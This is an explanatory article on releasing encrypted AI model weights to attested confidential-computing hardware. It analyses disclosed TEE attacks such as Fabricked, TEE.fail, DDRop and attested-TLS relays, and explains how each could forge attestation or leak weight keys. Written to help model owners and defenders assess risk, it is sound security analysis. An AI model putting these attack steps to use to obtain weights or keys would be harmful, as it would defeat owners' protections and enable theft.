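# Model weights released to attested hardware, and what cannot be undone after a hardware flaw

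## How encrypted weights are released to a host's machine

The weights of a neural network are the numbers it learns in training. The largest models have hundreds of billions to a few trillion of them. Anyone with a copy of the weights and the architecture (the arrangement of the operations that use the weights) can run the model without its maker's permission. Companies that want to keep a model's weights private therefore tend to run it on machines they control and sell access over a network, so that customers send and receive text but never hold the weights.

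Confidential computing is a set of hardware techniques that lets a model owner send encrypted weights to a machine owned or run by someone else, called the host. The owner releases the decryption key only after the machine's hardware has proved what it is and which software it is running. The hardware should then keep the host from reading the weights, even while the model runs on the host's machine.

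### Why an owner would ship its weights at all

Owners release encrypted weights to machines they don't control mainly to serve customers with sensitive data. The introduction to NVIDIA's 2026 reference architecture for proprietary models describes most inference (running a trained model to get answers) as a compromise. AI companies protect their weights by serving them from the cloud, while enterprise customers would rather process their data in places they control and, at high volume, avoid paying per request. Publishing the weights would suit these customers, but the weights would no longer be secret. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security firm Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, adds two more uses. An owner can rent cloud machines without sharing the model with the cloud provider, and it can place a model at edge sites near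 its users to reduce delay.

In NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories*, the model's owner fears that the host's administrators will copy the model, the host fears that the owner's software is malicious, and the people whose data the model processes fear both of them. The owner can't simply ask for administrator rights and guard the machine itself, because the host doesn't trust the owner's software.

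Plaintext weights have to exist somewhere inside the host's machine for as long as the model runs, because a processor has to multiply the actual numbers. Encrypting the files on disk and in transit doesn't protect the weights during that time. Homomorphic encryption computes on data without decrypting them, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic say it is not yet mature enough for inference at this scale.

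### The parts

The decrypted weights exist inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor that should keep code and data secret even from the machine's administrator. A confidential virtual machine runs entirely inside a TEE, including its operating system. Intel sells this feature as TDX and AMD as SEV-SNP. Large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), so the protection must cover GPUs too. A confidential GPU accepts work only over a protected channel from a confidential virtual machine, and it can prove its identity.

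The proof is an attestation report, which Intel calls a quote. It states which platform, firmware versions and software are running, and the hardware signs it with a private key called the attestation key. The report identifies the software by measurements, which are cryptographic hashes of what the machine loaded into the TEE, so changing one byte of the software changes the value. For the hardware part, the vendor publishes signed data about acceptable versions and certificates, called verification collateral. A service called a key broker checks attestation reports and hands out decryption keys under the model owner's policy.

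The trusted computing base (TCB) is all the hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for the secrecy to hold. *Security Model*, which documents an encrypted hosting service from the AI company Cohere, includes in the TCB the CPU and its firmware, the NVIDIA GPU and its firmware, Intel's attestation service, the pipeline that builds the software image, the container images and the client's own environment. Some of the low-level vendor firmware is closed source. Attestation can show only that this firmware is genuine and at a known version, so it may still have a flaw that nobody has found.

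### One release, step by step

NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* gives the order of events, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the cryptography of the key delivery. The GPU's part comes from a white paper, Nertney and Mandakolathur's *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (2025). Four objects do the work:

```
C = Encrypt(weight key, weights)
B = Encrypt(wrapping key, weight key)
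R = Sign(attestation key, [measurements, firmware versions, nonce, public key P])
D = Encrypt(P, weight key)
```

C is the set of encrypted files, B is the wrapped key, R is the attestation report, and D is the package that carries the weight key to the host's machine. In practice, R consists of two reports, one from the CPU and one from the GPU.

1. The owner encrypts the files. It builds and signs the software image that will run in the confidential virtual machine, and encrypts the weights under a symmetric weight key. Up to this point plaintext weights exist only on the owner's side. They go on existing there unless the owner destroys them, and a leftover copy may be easier to steal than anything at the host's site.

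2. The owner wraps the weight key. A key management system holds a second key, the wrapping key, and encrypts the weight key under it. From now on the ability to decrypt depends on what that system's policy permits. Anyone who can edit the policy can, in effect, read the weights.

3. The owner ships the ciphertext. The host can store C, and copy it as often as it likes, without being able to read it. A copy made today stays useful to a thief, though: whoever obtains the weight key years later can decrypt the files then, with no further access to any TEE.

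4. The host boots the confidential virtual machine. It sets up the firmware, the launch software and the GPU's confidential mode, then starts the owner's image while the hardware takes measurements. The GPU runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, and it agrees on a session key with the driver inside the virtual machine. The host can read the program in the image, which does no harm as long as the owner has put no unencrypted secrets there.

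5. The machine attests. The verifier sends a nonce, a random number for one use only. A client program in the virtual machine collects evidence from the CPU and the GPU along with the measurements, all bound to the nonce so that nobody can replay an old report. The host may watch this traffic; it contains no weights and no secret keys.

6. The verifier checks the policy. It compares the evidence with the owner's reference values, and may pass the GPU's part to a service that NVIDIA runs. By NVIDIA's list it refuses stale evidence, unexpected firmware or measurements, disabled security features, revoked collateral and unapproved GPU states. The plaintext weights are still only with the owner.

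7. The key broker delivers the key. The report contains a public key, P, that the TEE generated for this occasion. The broker has the weight key unwrapped, encrypts it to P and sends back D. A host that relays a genuine report over its own network connection thus receives a package it can't open, because the matching private key is inside the TEE.

8. The virtual machine decrypts the files. This is the first moment at which plaintext weights exist at the host's site. They sit in the memory of the confidential virtual machine, which the CPU encrypts, so an administrator who dumps that memory gets ciphertext.

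9. The driver loads the weights into the GPU. It encrypts them again under the session key and puts them in a bounce buffer, a stretch of shared memory that the host can read but that holds only ciphertext. The GPU fetches them, decrypts them and keeps them in its protected memory. On Blackwell, the GPU generation after Hopper, a directly encrypted link can replace the buffer if the CPU supports it.

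This process puts plaintext weights on the host's machine, in the virtual machine's memory at least during loading and in the GPU's memory for as long as the model is served. It also puts the weight key in the virtual machine. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, while a 256-bit key takes up only 32 bytes, and the host already has the ciphertext that the key decrypts. A limit on outgoing traffic might therefore slow the theft of the weights, but it would hardly hinder someone who had obtained the key.

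Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe a variant in which only the accelerator can obtain the key, and the CPU passes along ciphertext it can't read. Protecting the weights would then not depend on the CPU's TEE, whereas NVIDIA's procedure needs both TEEs to remain secure.

### Whether the GPU encrypts its memory

NVIDIA's technical documents do not support the common description of all confidential GPUs as having encrypted memory. GPU memory can be protected by access control or by encryption. With access control, the chip refuses requests from outside, but the contents are stored as plaintext. With encryption, the contents are unreadable even to someone who has attached a probe to the memory. Access control is enough against an administrator using software tools, but it may not stop someone with physical access to the hardware.

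On Hopper GPUs, which include the H100 and H200, NVIDIA relies on access control, using hardware firewalls to keep the CPU and other GPUs out of a protected region of memory. Data inside that region are in plaintext. NVIDIA reasons that common tools such as interposers (small circuits placed between a processor and its memory to read or alter the traffic) can't easily reach the memory because it sits in the same package as the processor.

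Whether a Blackwell GPU encrypts its memory depends on the product. NVIDIA (2025) states in its August release notes that the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition encrypts traffic between the GPU and its external memory chips. The entries for Hopper and for the B200, the data-centre model, do not state this. Nertney and Mandakolathur mention keys that encrypt "the virtual machine and GPU memories", which might mean that every confidential GPU encrypts its memory, but their detailed account of encryption covers only data entering and leaving the GPU. It is safer for an owner to treat the B200's memory as access-controlled, not encrypted, until NVIDIA clearly states otherwise. For the newer Vera Rubin systems, NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* promises protection of GPU memory without specifying the method.

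| GPU | Contents of GPU memory | Traffic between GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100, H200) | Plaintext behind access controls | Unencrypted in the eight-GPU mode |
| Blackwell B200 | No clear statement of encryption | Encrypted, for up to eight GPUs |
| RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell | GPU encrypts traffic to external memory | None in the August 2025 release, which allowed one GPU per virtual machine |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | "Protected", method unstated | Inside one security domain of 72 GPUs |

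Outsiders can check only some of this. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), an independent study, reconstructs the system by experiment, but offers "well-reasoned speculations" about components that experiments couldn't reach. A model owner therefore relies on the vendor's claims for much of the GPU's security.

### Roles and exclusions in NVIDIA's reference architecture

NVIDIA publishes its architecture for proprietary models on customer hardware in two editions, one for plain virtual machines and one for Kubernetes, the common system for managing software containers. The Kubernetes edition's *Limitations and Open Questions* page is dated 1 June 2026. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* assigns the roles. The model provider, or model owner, defines the approved workload and the conditions of release. The platform operator runs the physical machine, its firmware, network and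 monitoring. NVIDIA trusts the operator to launch the service properly and keep it running, but not with keys or decrypted memory. The enterprise data owner decides which data go in and which logs to keep. A key-release authority holds the reference values, the verifier's policy and the key management system. A customer that runs the model in its own building may well be both operator and data owner, and is then the host in both roles.

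The same table denies the model provider access to the customer's infrastructure and operational logs. This protects the customer's privacy, but a provider that later suspects theft has to ask the customer, the party it meant to keep away from the weights, for most of the local evidence.

In NVIDIA's flow, the provider uploads its keys and release policy to a key management system on the customer's premises. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn against roughly this arrangement, because if anyone other than the model owner controls that system, and only software policies protect it, whoever runs it is technically able to decrypt the weights. NVIDIA's response is to give the key-release authority no administrative control of the host by default. The authority may also keep keys in a hardware security module (a tamper-resistant device for storing keys). Whether these measures suffice depends on who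 serves as the key-release authority under a given contract.

NVIDIA says the architecture doesn't protect against threats including vulnerable inference code inside the virtual machine, a compromised attestation or key-release administrator, and "side channels, or physical attack". A side channel is a leak through a by-product of computing, such as timing or the use of a shared cache. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* for Kubernetes excludes side channels and physical attack in the same words. In the earlier white paper, Nertney and Mandakolathur count "basic physical attacks" as in scope and say the design should defeat interposers on the PCIe and DDR memory buses. They exclude only sophisticated physical attacks and denial of service.

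Excluding physical attacks from the threat model is perhaps tolerable for a cloud deployment, since a large provider has guards, vetted staff and a reputation to lose. On a customer's premises, however, the weights are meant to be hidden from the host itself, which has the machine and can open it at leisure.

### The design by Anthropic and Pattern Labs

Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume a stronger attacker than NVIDIA's operator role implies, one who controls every machine and network around the TEE, including the storage that holds the encrypted weights. In their design, a small program inside the TEE loads and runs the model. The program contains none of the owner's secrets and can serve many different models. All parties can audit its source code, and they can verify the finished program by building it themselves and comparing the results. The key management system logs each decryption.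 For especially risky models, the owner can keep that system offline and connect it only when the service has to load weights.

The paper draws on *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research organisation RAND that grades weight security from SL1 to SL5. For the two highest levels, which address attackers up to the most capable states, RAND asks for a TEE that is protected against physical attack and that generates and stores the weight encryption keys itself. A deployment that follows NVIDIA's architecture and accepts its exclusions would appear not to meet the requirement for physical protection. The customer-side key management system doesn't obviously meet the requirement on encryption keys either.

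The paper classes flaws in the TEE itself as systemic risks, meaning risks in the components the system relies on rather than mistakes in combining them. Its examples include side channels against the CPU's isolation, physical attacks such as cold boot (reading memory chips shortly after cutting the power), flaws in an accelerator's firmware, and theft of the private keys behind attestation. Someone who steals an attestation key can make the procedure above fail at step 7 without breaking into a running TEE. The thief signs a false report containing a public key they chose, and the broker encrypts the weight key to it.

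To address systemic risks, the paper advises owners to watch for public disclosures and patch promptly. At RAND's top security level, it also advises them to employ a team that looks for unknown flaws in these components. Following this advice is sensible and shortens the time a flaw can be exploited, but it doesn't protect weights that someone copied before the patch.

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) calls the work an early sketch. It describes a small trusted loader, running in a separate virtual machine, that accepts only programs signed after review by several engineers. Anthropic's own plans were more modest. Because the means of sharing encrypted host memory with an accelerator weren't well established, it said it would meanwhile rely on its compute providers for physical security and for the hypervisor, the software that keeps virtual machines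 apart. That is reasonable for a company renting from large cloud providers, but the same reliance would not be reasonable for machines in a customer's server room.

### Current offerings

Fortanix (2026), a security company whose components NVIDIA uses in its virtual-machine edition, announced a product in March 2026 that releases keys only to verified workloads, so that enterprises can run a provider's model without handling plaintext weights. For model owners, Fortanix packages the encrypted model into a confidential virtual machine image and releases keys after both the CPU and the GPU pass attestation. It markets this as a current product, with key storage on the customer's premises or as a service, and claims that no administrator, cloud operator or insider can access the weights. Given NVIDIA's exclusions, that claim is too strong, because it holds only against people using normal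 means of control over a machine, and only while the TEE has no exploitable flaw.

Cohere's Model Vault Encrypted uses the same kind of hardware, but to protect customers' prompts and responses, which Cohere promises nobody can read, including its own staff. The model runs inside the same boundary, but Cohere does not list keeping the weights from the host as an aim. It lists side channels and deep physical access as residual risks, and its documentation does not give the service's release stage. "Confidential AI" on a product page could therefore refer to protecting the customer's data or the model's weights, and a buyer or regulator needs to check which.

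*Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025), from the enterprise software company Red Hat, describes weights shipped as encrypted container images and decrypted only inside an attested TEE. It states that the work was not part of a supported product. By the time of NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations*, Red Hat offered the confidential GPU features in its container platform as a Technology Preview, its label for features it doesn't yet support for production use.

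## Reading a disclosure: what the flaw lets an attacker take

Between the autumn of 2025 and September 2026, researchers disclosed at least eight attacks on the TEEs of Intel and AMD. The announcements look much alike. Each has a name, usually a website, and a claim that the attack breaks confidential computing. A model owner needs to tell them apart, because one flaw may expose a model only while it runs on the affected machine, while another may let a thief collect the weight key for a model that has never run there. Four questions do most of the sorting:

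1. Does the attacker get to read a running victim's memory, forge a measurement, or extract an attestation key?
2. Does the attack need physical access, or only control of the host's software?
3. Which processor generations does it affect?
4. Can the vendor fix it on machines already in use?

### What each answer means for the weights

A flaw that lets an attacker read memory exposes whatever the confidential virtual machine holds at the time. That includes the plaintext weights during loading, and the weight key for as long as the software keeps it. An owner can have its software erase the weight key after use, but this probably doesn't help much, because the virtual machine also holds the session key it shares with the GPU. A host that recorded the encrypted transfer to the GPU might be able to decrypt it with the session key. This kind of flaw still exposes only models that ran on that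 machine.

Some flaws let an attacker read memory even though their disclosures don't mention it. *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a flaw that lets a malicious host shift the stack pointer inside a confidential virtual machine. The stack pointer marks where a program's current working data are, and by moving it the host can make the victim run code the host chooses. That code can read everything in the virtual machine, including the weight key.

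Side channels usually give the host less than a full copy. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) responds to a paper showing that data inside confidential virtual machines can be inferred from cache behaviour and timing. Intel says software inside the TEE can prevent this by following the company's coding guidance. An owner still shouldn't dismiss such leaks. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) lists two earlier attacks, HyperTheft and CipherSteal, that used the visible ciphertext in memory to leak neural network weights and users' inputs.

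A host that can forge a measurement does not need the owner's virtual machine to be running. The host starts its own virtual machine with a program that copies out every secret it receives. It then uses the flaw to make the hardware sign a report with the measurement of the owner's approved image. Because the measurement matches, the key broker sends the weight key to the host's program. A model that the owner plans to release next month is as exposed as one already in service, provided the host can get the encrypted files and reach the broker.

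A thief who extracts an attestation key can sign a false report on an ordinary laptop, without a TEE, and the laptop then receives the weight key. The thief can also use the attestation key long after the attack on the original machine has ended.

Any host can mount a software-only attack because it controls its own software, and so can an intruder in the host's management systems. The attacker can repeat the attack on many machines with little extra effort. A physical attack requires a visit to each machine, which limits its scale unless a visit yields an attestation key. One such key may be enough to request the weight key of every model whose release policy accepts that kind of platform.

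Which processor generations the flaw affects determines which past and planned releases the owner has to worry about. Researchers can usually test only a few processors, so the flaw may affect more than the ones they tested. The vendor's advisory may list others.

If the vendor can fix the flaw in firmware, the new version number appears in attestation reports, and the owner of the weights can refuse machines that lack it. If there is no fix, a vulnerable machine's report looks the same as it did before the disclosure, and the owner must use other grounds to decide whether to trust the machine.

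### Fabricked: a software attack on AMD

Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, all at ETH Zurich, published Fabricked in April 2026. An AMD server processor consists of several chips joined by an interconnect called Infinity Fabric, which routes each request to memory or to a device. A table in memory, the reverse map table, records the owner and permissions of every 4 KiB page. The hardware checks this table to stop the hypervisor from writing to a confidential virtual machine's pages. When the server activates SEV-SNP, a security co-processor inside the CPU fills in the table.

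AMD lets the motherboard's firmware set some of the routing rules, even though AMD's threat model treats that firmware as untrusted. The firmware should then send the co-processor a request to lock the rules. A malicious version skips the request, and the co-processor didn't check. The host can then route the co-processor's writes away from memory while the co-processor is filling in the table. The table keeps whatever the host put there, and the co-processor still reports that SEV-SNP has started successfully.

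A host that controls the table can overwrite a protected page where the co-processor keeps each virtual machine's settings. Schlüter and colleagues used this in two ways.

The researchers switched a victim into debug mode, in which the hypervisor may ask the co-processor to decrypt any of the victim's memory. The settings page, which holds the debug bit, is encrypted under a key the host doesn't know, so the host can't write a chosen value. But it can write arbitrary ciphertext, which decrypts to effectively random bits, so half the time the debug bit is set to 1. Ten attempts in a row all fail about once in a thousand times. In 1,006 experiments the researchers needed 1.97 attempts on average, and the mean duration was 1.59 milliseconds. The victim can't detect the failed attempts.

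They also forged a measurement, with a method that worked every time. The host boots the approved image once, saves the encrypted measurement from its settings page, boots a different image and pastes in the saved value. The co-processor then signs a report for the approved image, even though the other one is running.

The debug attack happens after attestation, so the owner's broker may have received an accurate report, released the key to the right program, and still lost the key soon afterward. A stricter check of the report would have helped only if it ruled out the vulnerable firmware.

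Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports a 100% success rate with no physical access and no code running in the victim. The researchers showed this on one Zen 5 processor, an EPYC 9135. They had no suitable motherboard for Zen 3 or Zen 4, and they didn't try rented cloud machines, where providers restrict firmware changes and a mistake could have disabled the machine. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) describes the flaw as affecting "some Zen 5-based products", but it lists fixes for the EPYC 7003, 8004, 9004 and 9005 series, which go back to Zen 3, so the list of fixes is the safer guide for owners.

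AMD released the firmware for those four series between 26 November and 15 December 2025 and published the advisory on 14 April 2026. Schlüter and colleagues name two causes: the check on the lock is missing, and the co-processor's memory requests follow the routing rules for devices. They couldn't tell whether correcting the routing would require a new processor generation, but they say locking the rules and then rebuilding the co-processor's map of memory is enough to stop Fabricked.

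AMD's severity score is a poor guide to the risk Fabricked poses to model weights. AMD scores the flaw 5.9 on CVSS, the common scale from 0 to 10, with a high impact on integrity and none on confidentiality. Fabricked demonstrates arbitrary reads of a victim's memory, which is hard to reconcile with no impact on confidentiality. An owner that handles only flaws scored "high" or above would have passed over this one.

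Fabricked is also one of a series of attacks. *RMPocalypse*, from October 2025, corrupted the same table during start-up and likewise led to debug mode and false attestation. XCA, the project that also hosts Fabricked, published *Mior* in September 2026. *Mior* also changes the routing, so that the co-processor reads from and writes to a device the attacker controls. The host can then read a victim's memory or forge reports using software alone. Fixing one route through the interconnect evidently didn't close the others.

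Fabricked leaves open whether Intel's hardware is safer. Schlüter and colleagues wanted to study Intel as well but gave up because the mechanism that checks its configuration is proprietary and undocumented. They cite a Google Project Zero review that found no weaknesses in TDX against malicious motherboard firmware, though its reviewers complained about the lack of specifications and source code. In February 2026, Intel (2026) also published a high-severity advisory for the TDX module, the trusted firmware that manages confidential virtual machines, and released updates for software flaws that could allow information disclosure or escalation of privilege.

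### Why the memory bus leaks

TEE.fail and DDRop, and the attacks that preceded them, all start from the way server processors encrypt memory. In simplified form:

```
ciphertext = Encrypt(memory key, address, data)
```

The formula stays the same from one write to the next, so writing the same data to the same address twice produces the same ciphertext. This deterministic encryption lets an observer learn to recognise values without decrypting them. The formula also doesn't check freshness, so if someone keeps an old ciphertext at its address, the processor decrypts it without detecting that it is out of date.

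Processor makers accepted weaker protection so they could cover more memory. Chuang, Seto and colleagues explain in *TEE.fail* that Intel's earlier design for client machines offered better protection but covered only 512 MB, while the server design covers up to 1 TB. A large model might not fit in a virtual machine with the older protection.

WireTap and Battering RAM showed both weaknesses in 2025 on DDR4, the older generation of server memory. Both attacked SGX, an Intel TEE that protects a single program, called an enclave. Intel also uses SGX to sign attestation reports for TDX. In WireTap, a passive attack, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue watched encrypted traffic and built a dictionary from ciphertext to plaintext, according to Intel. Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, was an active attack that made two addresses point to the same memory cell,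 so that an attacker could read and write protected data. It could also falsify attestation on AMD's SEV-SNP. Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, puts the cost of the WireTap setup at about $1,000 and the Battering RAM interposer at under $50.

Battering RAM was limited to DDR4, but SecurityWeek reported in early October 2025 that the researchers expected a more advanced interposer to work on DDR5, since nobody had fixed the underlying problem. The first DDR5 attack became public the same month.

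### TEE.fail: extracting the key that vouches for reports

TEE.fail extended the passive method to DDR5, using an interposer that reads memory traffic but doesn't alter it. Chuang and colleagues built the equipment from second-hand parts for under $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000.

The attack targeted the provisioning certification key (PCK) at the start of Intel's chain of signatures. Each Intel platform has a PCK, which Intel certifies as belonging to a genuine processor. An Intel-signed enclave uses the PCK to certify the platform's attestation key, which signs the attestation reports. Both SGX and TDX depend on this chain. Anyone who holds a PCK can certify attestation keys they made themselves, and a verifier will still trace the signatures back to Intel.

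To make a signature, the enclave repeatedly looks up values in a precomputed table, using the next few bits of the secret key to choose each one. The encryption is deterministic, so an observer who can't read the values can still build a dictionary of their ciphertexts and recognise each one as it crosses the bus. Every match reveals a few more bits of the key. According to the researchers' poster, one signing operation was enough to recover the key.

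The processor was fully patched and had the status "UpToDate" in Intel's verification system, so reports signed through the stolen PCK also verified as up to date. Even an owner with the strictest version requirements and fresh collateral would have released the weight key to a machine with no TEE.

The result on AMD's Zen 5 was narrower. AMD had added a feature that hides a confidential virtual machine's ciphertext from the hypervisor, but not from a device on the memory bus. Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, while it ran inside a confidential virtual machine. They don't claim to have extracted the key an AMD processor uses to sign its attestation reports.

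Guarding Intel's signing enclave wouldn't be enough, because the researchers also took a private key directly from a running application on Secret Network, a blockchain system, without using the stolen PCK. A similar attack might also expose a weight key in memory. However, the dictionary method works on secrets that a program uses in a repetitive, predictable way, and it isn't a general means of copying terabytes of weights.

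### How TEE.fail borrowed a GPU's report

TEE.fail matters particularly to model owners because it also defeated NVIDIA's attestation, without relying on any flaw in a GPU. Chuang and colleagues presented a genuine NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as if it came from their own, then ran GPU workloads outside any TEE while passing the check.

They tested this on two applications built with dstack, Phala Network's toolkit for running software containers in TDX. One hosts programming notebooks and the other is a front end for a language model. Both passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without TEE protection.

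The likely reason is that a GPU report shows only that some genuine NVIDIA GPU with approved firmware answered the verifier's nonce. Trusted software in the confidential virtual machine must establish that the GPU is attached to that machine and receives its work over a protected channel. The verifier trusts that software because of the CPU's report. If the CPU's report is false, the software may not be running at all, and the attacker can forward the nonce to a GPU anywhere and return its response.

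NVIDIA's procedure requires reports from both the CPU and the GPU, but once an attacker can forge the CPU report, the GPU report is in effect no further barrier. The variant by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, in which only the accelerator can obtain the weight key, should hold up better. If an attacker submitted a borrowed GPU report, the broker would encrypt the key so that only the GPU that produced the report could decrypt it.

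### DDRop: making writes disappear

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) attacks the freshness of memory rather than its secrecy. It uses an interposer that makes a DDR5 memory module discard selected writes without the processor detecting it. The old ciphertext stays in place, and the processor later decrypts it as if it were current. The parts cost $159 per system when bought for ten systems, excluding labour and development. The team, from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google, has released the designs.

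Earlier DDR5 interposers needed bulky equipment and a slower memory bus, which made them easier to notice. DDRop runs at full speed, and an attacker can install it in minutes. The attacker must also control the host's software, as the host's operator already does, and can carry out the rest of the attack from that software. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports the researchers' claim that DDRop is the first active interposer attack on DDR5 and the first to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system.

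On Intel TDX, trusted firmware keeps an encrypted page table for each confidential virtual machine, which maps the machine's addresses to physical memory. When the firmware adds a page to this table, it writes empty entries there. If the interposer drops those writes, the page still holds old ciphertext that the attacker prepared, which decrypts to entries the attacker chose. The attacker's own virtual machine can then reach any physical address, including those that hold the firmware's records about other virtual machines.

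The consequences depend on which of two integrity modes the machine uses. Logical integrity is the default. Cryptographic integrity adds a check that detects memory contents written under another virtual machine's key.

Under logical integrity, the researchers switched a victim into debug mode. As in Fabricked, they could write only effectively random bits, so each attempt had a 50% chance of success. The host could then copy the victim's memory in plaintext and restore the original ciphertext. The victim kept running, and its attestation status didn't change.

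Cryptographic integrity blocks tampering with data encrypted under the victim's key, but it doesn't stop attackers from forging the measurement of their own virtual machine. That machine's records are encrypted under its own key, so the attacker can write the exact measurement of an approved workload into them, and the firmware issues a valid report containing it.

Cryptographic integrity stops the debug attack, so requiring it would protect a model already running on the machine. The host could still start a false copy of the owner's loader, pass attestation and request the weight key again. Because the broker gives the same key to every machine that passes, the host would get everything the debug attack would have given it. In 2025 Intel recommended cryptographic integrity as additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM, and noted that it is available on 5th Generation Xeon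 and on Xeon 6 processors with performance cores. That advice was reasonable for Battering RAM, but a broker that relies on the measurement alone gains little from it against DDRop.

DDRop doesn't extract an attestation key, so the attacker needs the modified machine to forge each report. The number of false releases therefore depends on which models' release policies accept that machine. An attacker who uses TEE.fail to extract a Provisioning Certification Key (PCK) can forge reports from anywhere.

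DDRop has a weaker effect on AMD platforms than on Intel's. De Meulemeester and colleagues say that it can interfere with protected virtual machines on both, but they claim to have forged attestation only on Intel's TDX. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* also calls the impact on AMD's SEV-SNP more limited and says that a simple software patch isn't feasible.

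### Connections that end at another machine

A broker can receive an accurate attestation report from sound hardware and still send its secrets to the wrong machine. This risk arises in attested TLS, which combines attestation with TLS, the protocol that secures most web connections. The two sides of a TLS connection first agree on keys in a handshake, then use them to encrypt their traffic. Many attested systems deliver the attestation report during the handshake.

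*Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) examined seven ways of tying the report to the connection. It used ProVerif, a tool that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks, and found that none of the seven ties the report to the keys that encrypt the later traffic. An attacker can therefore carry out a relay attack, making a client accept a report from one machine while the client talks to another. A related analysis, *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, found that Intel's RA-TLS and a draft internet standard allow diversion attacks, in which a connection meant for one server ends up at another.

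The affected products include Edgeless Systems' Contrast and Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw*. The first public advisory, in March 2026, covered Cocos AI, a confidential computing system for AI workloads. Sardar and colleagues say the Edgeless and Meta implementations were still vulnerable in September. Their document is an internet draft, which anyone may submit and which has no official standing, but the ESORICS 2026 security conference accepted the underlying paper.

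The relay attack works only if the attacker first obtains the temporary private key bound to the attestation report, a condition some news coverage left out. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-33697* says this takes physical access or an advanced side-channel attack. Sardar and colleagues reply that an attacker can get the key without physical access, for instance if faulty software or a weak source of random numbers makes it predictable. They point to a flaw in AMD's Zen 5 that could make it return poorly random numbers while signalling success, though they don't claim that the flaw broke any particular product. Anjuna, which sells confidential computing software, accepts the finding in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* but objects to headlines that declared confidential computing broken. It argues that the researchers broke one way of building the protocol and left the hardware and attestation itself intact.

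Anjuna has a commercial interest in this distinction, but it is correct and determines the repair. Developers can fix the flaw without replacing processors by moving the attestation to after the handshake, where it can cover the keys in use, as Sardar and colleagues urge.

The release procedure described earlier, which encrypts the weight key to the report's public key, gives no protection once the thief has the matching private key. Brokers that send the weight key over an attested TLS connection without that extra layer of encryption depend more heavily on the protocol. Their owners should check whether the attestation covers the keys that encrypt the traffic. A processor flaw that lets an attacker read memory can also compromise connections, because it can expose the temporary key.

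### Whether physical attacks count

Intel and AMD don't dispute that the interposer attacks work, but say they never promised that their products would withstand them. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists 4th and 5th Generation Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6 as the platforms concerned, and says the research doesn't change Intel's position that such attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no mitigations because AMD also considers such attacks out of scope. Both companies took the same view of DDRop.

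In 2021, before the attacks, Intel stated that its server memory encryption gives limited secrecy, and no integrity or replay protection, against someone with physical access. Intel also advises anyone who relies on a platform to find out how well its owner protects it physically. Leaving physical security to the owner makes some sense in a large cloud provider's guarded data centre.

The researchers reply that the host is the adversary. De Meulemeester and colleagues point out that confidential computing is meant to protect data even from the cloud provider, which has physical possession of the machine. They list insiders, tampering during delivery and legal compulsion as ways to get the brief access DDRop needs. Chuang and colleagues argue that the vendors' threat model does not match actual use, since many applications adopt TEEs so that they do not have to trust the operator. Some of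 those applications let anyone join with a machine in any location.

The vendors and the researchers both describe the products accurately, but the researchers have the better argument when a customer runs a proprietary model in its own building, because the model's owner is trying to hide the weights from that customer. Sales material has also sometimes gone beyond the limits the vendors state. Nertney and Mandakolathur wrote in a white paper for NVIDIA that the design should defeat interposers on the DDR memory bus, but TEE.fail and DDRop show that the CPU part of that design doesn't.

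The out-of-scope ruling also makes it harder for an owner to learn of these attacks. Intel issued no CVE, the public identifier for a vulnerability, for WireTap or Battering RAM, and Sardar and colleagues list none for TEE.fail. An owner whose security team relies on a feed of CVEs might never hear of the attack that extracts attestation keys. Sardar and colleagues compare severity scores to argue that attested TLS, at 7.5, is among the weakest links in confidential computing. TEE.fail is arguably the worst of these cases for weights on a customer's premises, but it has no score because the vendors' threat model excludes it, and to that extent the comparison is unfair.

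Intel told Chuang and colleagues that no microcode update can change the memory encryption engine in current processors. According to The Hacker News (2025), the Battering RAM researchers said that a real defence would require a fundamental redesign of memory encryption. Until processors with that redesign exist, the remaining safeguards are outside the chip, chiefly control over where the machine is kept and who can open it.

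### The cases side by side

| Case | What the attacker gains | Access needed | Processors | Fix on existing machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX attestation keys | Physical, passive | 3rd Gen Xeon with DDR4 | None |
| Battering RAM (2025) | SGX memory and attestation keys; false attestation on AMD | Physical, active | Intel and AMD servers with DDR4 | None |
| TEE.fail (October 2025) | Intel's PCK, hence forged reports from any machine, plus borrowed NVIDIA reports; secrets of running programs on AMD | Physical, passive | 4th and 5th Gen Xeon, Xeon 6, AMD Zen 5 | None |
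| StackWarp (January 2026) | Code execution inside a running victim | Software only | AMD Zen 1 to Zen 5 | Microcode and firmware updates |
| Fabricked (April 2026) | Victim's memory; forged measurement | Software only | Shown on Zen 5; AMD lists fixes back to Zen 3 | Firmware update |
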